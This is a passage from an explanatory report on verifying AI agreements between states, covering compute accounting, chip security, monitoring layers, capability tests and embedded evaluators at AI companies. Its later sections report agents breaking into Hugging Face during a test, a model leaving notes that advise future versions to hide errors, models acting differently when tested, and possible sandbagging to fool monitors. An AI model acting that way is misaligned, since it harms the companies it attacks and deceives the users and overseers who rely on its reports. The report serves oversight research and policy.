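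Capacity determines the most training a state could do, but that maximum is often too high to be useful. Suppose a state truthfully declares 10,000 chips and inspectors confirm every one. The chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in six months at half their top speed, enough for 156 training runs at the draft's limit. To rule out even one such run based only on the amount of computing, inspectors would need reliable records of the chips' activity for more than 99% of that time.

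## Could an AI agreement verify how compute is used?

Compute use is a flow, which engineers can measure in GPU-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 GPU-hours available each day. Its operator might spend 150,000 of them on answering customers' questions and 60,000 on training, and leave the rest idle. A workload declaration says what an operator did with a given block of compute. If the operator has declared everything, the parts add up to the whole:

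chips × hours = training + inference + other computing + idle time

The IAEA balances its uranium accounts in much the same way, but its inspectors can weigh the uranium again because it stays in the plant. A GPU-hour leaves nothing behind on the chip, so monitors would have to rely on records made while the chips were running or check the finished results against the declaration.

### Declared and undeclared workloads

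Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, split the problem into two tasks. A monitor has to confirm that a state describes its declared workloads truthfully and that they follow the agreed rules. It also has to confirm that the state has not left out any large workload. Each task involves two claims:

| Task | What the monitor must establish | Example of a violation |
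|---|---|---|
| Check declared workloads | The state did the training or inference it declared | A false declaration |
| Check declared workloads | The declared work follows the rules | A truthful declaration of a model that skipped a required safety test |
| Look for undeclared workloads | Declared data centres did no other large work | A known data centre trains a second model |
| Look for undeclared workloads | No large group of chips is missing from the declaration | A secret data centre |

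If all four claims are true, the state can't have broken the rules on a large scale. A state that understands the monitoring system will cheat in whichever way is hardest to detect. If a monitor had a 90% chance of exposing a breach of any of three of these claims and a 30% chance for the fourth, its chance of catching such a state would be about 30%. Perfect logs from declared data centres would therefore be of little use if a state could easily hide chips elsewhere. Small violations of several claims could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest stricter limits for each claim, such as half the overall limit.

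They consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. For example, 5,000 H100 chips would supply 11 million GPU-hours in three months. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at half that speed the chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is one-twentieth of that, and most of the methods here would be too imprecise to enforce it.

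Baker and colleagues chose a high threshold partly because monitoring smaller workloads would intrude on ordinary computers. They admit that a powerful model might be dangerous even if its owner ran it on a small scale.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that depend on people. Each layer could in principle check all four claims.

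*Security features in the chips.* Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could record each workload and sign the record with a secret key inside the chip, to certify, for example, that the chip had produced a certain model from certain code and data. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties feed private data into a program that both have read beforehand, and the hardware releases only the program's output. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used some of them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

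These features give the clearest view of what a chip does, but they have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data centre chips in 2023, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

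Chips that train a model together exchange a lot of data. A network tap, a device on the cables between them, could log a random sample of that data for analysts to compare with the declared workload. In a discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a proposal on the web forum LessWrong, one participant describes a system in which the operator can't predict which cable the monitor will sample, or when. This resembles the hidden random inspections that Avenhaus and Krieger studied, and it should be easier to arrange with a sensor than with visiting inspectors.

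Monitors could add taps to existing data centres, but the most thorough monitoring would require taps that read all data sent between chips, and manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to accommodate them. The operator would also have to leave the data unencrypted or share the encryption key.

Power sensors would estimate how hard the chips had worked, and the monitor would compare that estimate with the declaration. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 GPUs declares workloads that should take nine days, but its power use over two weeks matches 13 days of full work. The four-day difference amounts to 960,000 GPU-hours.

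The monitor would check the declared work by repeating a few randomly chosen segments of a training run on its own trusted computers and seeing whether the results roughly matched. Researchers do not yet have complete tests for results faked by an operator. The sensors are also imprecise because they infer a chip's work from outside. Keeping errors small might require one sensor per chip, which could mean millions of devices. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

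Large AI projects involve many staff, any of whom might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. An agreement could protect and reward whistleblowers, let monitors interview staff, and rely on what national intelligence agencies find.

If 85 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be 82%. With five people, it would be 10%. Baker and colleagues expect a violator to use a small, carefully vetted group, and they warn that AI systems could reduce the number of engineers a project needs. A smaller group would probably weaken whistleblowing, interviews and espionage together, so they are less independent than a count of six layers suggests.

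| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Readiness, as Baker and colleagues judged it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each chip's work | Limited versions exist, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Total work done, with spot checks of the results | Needs better tests, sensors and trusted computers |
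| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies or admissions | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Already in use, but hard for other countries to check |

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer for general readers, separates methods that a state can use alone from those that need its rival's cooperation. Of the six methods, only national intelligence clearly belongs to the first group. A state that relied on any of the other five could lose it if its rival stopped cooperating, as Washington lost New START's inspections.

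Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states "could eventually verify compliance" if researchers solved a long list of problems. Their paper had not been peer reviewed, and it outlines plausible answers to those problems without testing them. The grants it lists for hardware research come to $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025. After inflation, that is less than the United States spent in an average year on monitoring two missile factories under the INF Treaty.

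### Prototypes

Engineers have started to build some of these tools. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips that uses network taps and reruns calculations to check them. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on such tools.

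This account comes from the developers and gives no error rates. A test on one rack also leaves out the hardest parts of the job, such as the scale of a real data centre and an operator with a government's resources. The arrangement at Lucid's test site is more encouraging than the equipment, because outside testers have rarely been able to test security features in AI chips and publish what they found.

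The prototypes also test narrower claims than Baker and colleagues' full list. Amodo gives three examples:

- A block of compute is only running inference.
- The model running on it is a specific one that has passed certain safety tests.
- A training run follows agreed code and data.

To check a pause in training at a site, a monitor would only need to confirm that the cluster there runs nothing but inference, without knowing what customers asked. The LessWrong participant also thought monitors should start by checking inference and rely on audits of finished models until training checks are ready.

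The field of AI verification is still small. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of an early two-day workshop in Berkeley, described verification as a problem that many influential people had noticed but nobody had organised work on. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop held on 17 May 2026 by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two American research groups. They discussed how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to model weights.

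### Declaring training runs in advance

Daley designed his hypothetical US-Chinese agreement to give warning. It would set no limit on capability, but a country that started a training run above the threshold without announcing it would violate the agreement even if the model turned out to be harmless.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a Chinese company plans a run of that size on 100,000 H100 chips. China declares the run to a secretariat that the two governments manage together. Chinese law requires the company, and any cloud provider it uses, to keep records that would show any alteration. The secretariat receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with its inventory of chips.

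If the records show 30,000 more chips in use than were declared, the secretariat can ask for managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see. The two governments will already have agreed what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

The run in this example would last about 23 days at half its peak speed. If analysis took a week and the governments needed another week to respond, the timing rule would require the secretariat to receive records at least every nine days. Six-monthly reports would arrive months after the run had finished.

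Daley says the agreement makes sense only if both governments expect a lead in AI to be temporary. Each would then give up a little surprise to avoid an emergency effort to catch up. If one country thought a large enough lead would be permanent, it would have no reason to warn its rival. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons, and Daley doubts that an AI race offers a comparable basis for restraint.

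Daley's agreement requires less of governments than a cap on training, which makes it easier to accept. It might also do less good, because a government could respond to each announcement by ordering a larger run of its own. The agreement would also need help from other countries that host chips or cloud services, but Daley leaves them out to keep the example simple.

### Logging every GPU-hour

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies account for all their compute instead of only their largest training runs. They want companies to be able to slow the development of more capable systems, show that they have done so, and keep using the same chips to serve customers.

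Each company would keep a database of its workloads. An entry for a research job would list the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time, the person responsible, and the code and data. An entry for a customer's request would list the model, the amount of text processed, and whether the company later trained on the result. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents.

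AI tools and human reviewers would then classify each workload by whether it helps make AI more capable. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, experimenting with better algorithms and preparing training data, as well as work that improves both capability and safety. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that many cases are unclear and that capabilities work is hard to define precisely.

In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, 66% of compute goes to capabilities work, including 2% that serves customers but also feeds into training. Another 19% only serves customers, 7% is idle, and the rest goes to safeguards and other research. In their example of a company that is slowing down, 20% goes to capabilities work and 51% to serving customers.

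The company would publish such a breakdown every two weeks, for instance, and a third-party auditor would check it. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute in that class was misclassified, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If 1% was, the chance would be 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the mistake from the project's description.

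Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where a false statement has legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's law SB 53 requires, and moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. Executives might still lie, and staff might conceal work from them. But Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to check more carefully if they are answerable for errors.

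An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, also called for rules on how companies allocate compute. It considered instead regulating companies based on how risky their systems were, but warned that risk assessment is subjective and therefore easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse. GPU-hours are less open to interpretation, but deciding which of them count as capabilities research still requires some subjective judgment.

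### What a 6% error could contain

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They claim that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

If the 6% applies to all of a company's compute, a company with one million H100-class chips, for example, would have about 20 million GPU-hours in that share out of the 336 million its chips supply in two weeks. At half of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, this comes to roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The training times that Scher and colleagues calculated imply a chip twice as fast, which would double the figure.

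The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. These thresholds trigger legal duties but do not ban training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains that lawmakers use such thresholds because more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities not yet seen in existing ones.

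| Error for one million chips | Uncertain GPU-hours in two weeks | Uncertain FLOP in two weeks | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 20 million | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4 days | 5.5 weeks |
| 1% | 3.4 million | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 weeks | 33 weeks |
| 0.1% | 0.3 million | 6 × 10²³ | 33 weeks | 6 years |

The error over two weeks would therefore be 3.6 times the European threshold, about a third of the Californian one, and nearly twice the 11 million GPU-hours in the earlier example of large-scale work. If a treaty banned single runs above 10²⁵, the audit could not rule out a violation in any two-week period unless its error were below about 1.7%.

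But Dean and Larsen want to verify how a company divides its compute, and for that an error of 6% may be good enough. In their examples, capabilities work falls from 66% to 20% of compute. For a company with a million chips, that would cut about 155 million GPU-hours every two weeks, nearly eight times the error. A company that claimed to be slowing down but had changed nothing would be easy to detect. However, a company that declared 20% could be using 26%, which is 30% more compute for capabilities work than it declared.

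The same percentage error also covers more compute as companies grow, a problem Cochran found with larger plutonium plants. If a company's compute grew 2.5-fold each year, auditors would have to cut the error from 6% to 2.4% after one year and about 1% after two to keep the amount of uncertain compute constant.

Baker and colleagues accept that violations cannot be prevented indefinitely, because there will be more chips and better algorithms. They think verification should let governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

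The 6% error for companies also probably would not apply to states. Company auditors can usually rely on records from cloud providers and chipmakers, on courts, and on a government that wants the truth. Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a government organises chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and AI companies to deceive a foreign monitor. Most computer security research does not address an opponent like that. An international version of Dean and Larsen's disclosure would need at least some of the taps, sensors and secure chips that engineers are now testing.

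### Whether better checks reveal more secrets

Daley expects that attempts to improve verification will undermine one another, because closer checks reveal more secrets. If the two governments limit what monitors see, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining uncertainty to demand more access. Better AI tools for analysing the records would catch more violations, but they would also let a rival infer more from the same data. For example, a rival might combine power use and running times to estimate how efficient a company's training methods are.

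Researchers who design privacy-preserving checks reply that a monitor can confirm a claim without seeing the evidence behind it. Amodo proposes that the parties define a narrow set of claims and withhold model weights, customer data and unrelated details of the data centre. With confidential computing, a monitor could test a model for banned capabilities and receive only a pass or a fail. Running 1,000 such tests every two weeks for a year would give the monitor about three kilobytes. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would be about 300 million times larger.

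Baker and colleagues also suggest a trusted cluster, a small computing centre secured by both sides. The monitor would supply and operate the machines so that it could trust the results. The inspected state would control the building and everything that left it, so that its data could go in but only a short answer could come out. Human inspectors would be more flexible than fixed tests, but they might remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues cite Harack and colleagues for the idea of physically isolating volunteer inspectors.

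These designs answer Daley's objection well when the secret is a model's weights or training data, but they don't help when the secret is the declared information itself. If China declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP starting on 1 March, the United States learns the size and timing of China's next major model. No cryptography can hide this, because the agreement exists to reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider data centre locations less sensitive, since Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were.

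Privacy-preserving equipment also creates new secrets to protect. Each government would have to be sure that the other's chips, sensors and software had no hidden functions, which may mean examining their designs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this could require large disclosures of intellectual property, but suggest that these might matter less than they seem, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken many leading chip designs. This argument is unlikely to persuade chipmakers. Publishing the verification methods would help both sides trust them, but would also help a state look for ways around them.

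Researchers from the United States and China would probably have to develop the equipment together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western authors, explores how governments could turn broad goals into claims that a monitor can check. It sets out three complementary approaches, labelled oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries accept will require more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

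Governments would also need a procedure for unclear results, since imprecise checks will produce many of them. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, including a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips in question and partial penalties. More intrusive checks would expose more of the other state's secrets, so a government might raise doubts to gain access. The parties would have to settle disputes faster than New START's twice-yearly commission could, since the run in the example above would last only 23 days.

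## Would verified compute still show what an AI system can do?

Suppose auditors could prove that a Chinese company had trained its newest model with exactly 10²⁶ FLOP. American officials would know how much computation the chips had done, but not what the model could do. Training methods improve, so the same compute produces a more capable model each year. Developers can also improve a finished model at low cost, in ways that would add little to the compute record. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists methods such as fine-tuning (a short extra round of training), access to software tools and better ways of structuring a model's answers to reasoning tasks.

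### How quickly a compute limit ages

Researchers measure algorithmic progress, the improvement in training methods, by how quickly it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If that compute falls threefold in a year, performance that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach last year takes 10²⁶ now. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about threefold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

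*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest estimate. It uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, which measure how well a model predicts the next word. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months (uncertainty range five to 14 months), a roughly threefold fall each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

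Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure capability more broadly. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale, on which the original GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used the same methods throughout. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted only to match last year's capability could therefore cut compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

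The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from one to 50 times a year, mostly because of *k*. Two of the Llama families imply a fourfold or fivefold yearly fall, and the third implies a 20-fold fall. The researchers were suspicious of the third result but had no strong reason to drop it. The estimate also assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities, and that methods improve at the same rate for small training runs as for large ones.

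Estimates of 16 to 60 times a year are for catching up, or matching a capability that another developer has already reached. A follower can train its model on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The follower's compute record would then leave out the compute that went into the stronger model. The 2025 study excluded distilled models for a similar reason, so its sixfold estimate and the catch-up range measure different things. The catch-up rate matters most to a government that wants to stop a known dangerous capability from spreading, while the slower rates are a better guide to when new capabilities will appear.

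If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after log 10 / log *r* years a fixed limit will allow capabilities that would have needed ten times that much compute when it was set. The table applies this to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁶ FLOP does what once took 10²⁷ | Limit that would be equally strict a year later |
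|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 15 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 times | 10 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

Governments could lower the limit every year, but monitoring would get harder. If inspectors initially had to find any hidden cluster of 10,000 chips and the limit fell sixfold each year, they would have to find clusters of about 1,700 chips after one year and about 280 after two. Satellites can spot a cluster of 10,000 chips, but probably not one of 280.

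Freezing the compute limit would still slow progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in a 2025 paper that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant, compared with 0.55 for leading models in practice. At the slower rate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about three and a half years, with an uncertainty range of two to ten years. The earlier paper found that extra compute had contributed more than better methods up to 2023, which would make a freeze more effective.

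Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, and a limit on single training runs doesn't restrict those experiments. Dean and Larsen's proposal to account for all of a company's compute would cover them, so it would probably also make a limit go out of date more slowly.

### Weights can't be recalled

Compute monitoring can expose a training run while it is happening. Once the run ends, the developer has a file of weights. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take about 13 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit network connection.

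Monitoring later compute therefore can't reveal how many finished models exist. If an agreement started next year, even perfect compute records from that day on would not show how many copies existed of models trained before then. The Iranian centrifuge rotors that inspectors lost track of will eventually wear out, and a patch can stop every copy of an exploit from working on up-to-date systems. Model weights don't wear out and can't be disabled by a patch, so one unmonitored training run leaves uncertainty for as long as the model is worth using.

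Running the hidden model also takes few chips. The terabyte model would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 undeclared. But a cluster that small could serve only a few users or run a few automated tasks at a time. A state would need far more hardware to run thousands of copies, and compute monitoring might detect it.

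Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of each declared model, but a little further training would change it, just as editing one line of an exploit changes its fingerprint. Deleting the weights in front of inspectors would not prove that no copies remained, and the same is true of an exploit. If an agreement is meant to prevent a model from existing, monitors have to act before training finishes. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips would give them about 23 days.

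### What tests can still measure

A monitor could directly test what a model can do. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

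METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In March METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.2 months, slower than METR's rate since 2024.

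If horizons double every four months, a state's six-monthly declaration of capability would understate the newest models' horizons almost threefold by the time the next declaration was due. To keep growth between reports to about 10%, the state would have to report every 17 days.

The tests also no longer give exact results. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so METR can't measure it without enough tasks that the model fails. Harder tasks are expensive to make because someone has to design them and find skilled people to spend days or weeks on each.

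Ordinary benchmarks similarly stop distinguishing between AI systems as scores approach 100%. In the statistical model that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2025, a system's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, following an S-shaped curve. A gap of zero gives a score of 50%. When the gap multiplied by the curve's steepness is four, the score is 98.2%, and when it is six, 99.8%. On a 100-question test, those two systems would differ by one or two answers, which errors in the answer key could easily hide.

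A test result of "at least 16 hours" could prove that a state had broken an eight-hour limit, but not that it had kept to a 40-hour limit. A government might also train its model to do badly on the test or give the monitor a weaker version.

Monitors could watch the speed of progress instead, as an early warning that one side was pulling ahead. The 2025 study tested this on simulated data in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled. Its method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when nothing had changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A government that treated every such alarm as evidence of cheating would often wrongly accuse its rival, so the method is better suited to deciding when to ask questions.

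### Tests at release and evaluators on site

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models briefly, shortly before release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before release. One answered more than three weeks and another more than two. If a company used a model internally for three months and outsiders tested it only in the last three weeks, the model would have been in use for more than two months before any outsider examined it.

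In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons why this falls short. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Many risks depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And models can behave differently when they recognise a test.

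Several incidents in 2026 involved models that the public couldn't yet use. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

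OpenAI also found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A developer might train this behaviour out before release, and an evaluator who saw only the released model would never learn of it. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control", a number no court has yet tested, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

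Evaluators who work inside the company could see such behaviour as it develops, though not necessarily quickly. OpenAI's own staff had full access, but the company concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Outsiders with less access would probably not have been faster, but they have less reason than the company to play down what they find.

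METR tried an approach in between. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models from 16 February to 16 March. The dates were fixed and didn't depend on a release, so the companies couldn't avoid the assessment by keeping a model in-house. The report still covers only that month, and at the rate METR has measured, task horizons would have doubled by mid-June.

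### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, but the results have differed.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what the company removed.

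Other evaluators get less access. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier work on a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity group in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't publish because it is commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't apply even the rough formulas above, and have to rely on evaluators who have seen the figures. But METR's staff can't normally see the model's architecture, which helps determine how much capability a given amount of compute produces. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that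 the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to the state, and banks can't choose them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their assignments are narrower:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
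- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can sample checkpoints, versions of the model saved partway through training.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

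Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, so the public will learn least about the models that tests at release miss. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

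In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise.

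The OpenAI assessments also mostly cover whether models behave as intended and whether the company's safeguards work. They may include little about how capable the models are, which a foreign government would want to know.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. It describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, an internal team should test whether that monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator should test it again, and an independent committee of the board should make sure the company fixes any problems.

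The accord is voluntary. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, it names no agency to supervise the companies, sets no penalties or standards for auditors, and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares it with the agreements that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States negotiates with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, which doesn't commit them to doing so. They do commit to meeting regularly to set standards.

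The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI linked its four assessments to it, and the text suggests that governments may later turn the steps into law.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. New START, by comparison, specified 43 types of notification.

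The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the two leaders met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Learning how a rival tests its models is useful, but it doesn't reveal the test results.

They met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff (2026). The next day Trump, who had resisted regulating AI, announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when negotiators would write them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In its account, China promised more cooperation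 on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

| Arrangement | Verification method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report, early 2026 | Inspection during one fixed window | Companies took part voluntarily |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Resident inspection, including of the company's own risk declarations | Anthropic chooses the evaluators |
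| OpenAI's assessors | Temporary inspections with a narrow scope | Limits on access and publication |
| White House accord | Inspections by auditors, without agreed standards | No legal force |
| US-China incident channel | Notifications | No published list of incidents to report |
| US-China dialogue and "joint guardrails" | None so far | No published terms |

None of these arrangements requires either government to declare its country's compute or AI capabilities to the other. The inspectors all work for private organisations that the companies invited in, whereas the Americans who lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk worked for the rival government. According to Clubic, Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR partly because the evaluators may also work for other AI companies. Anthropic would presumably show a Chinese inspector much less.
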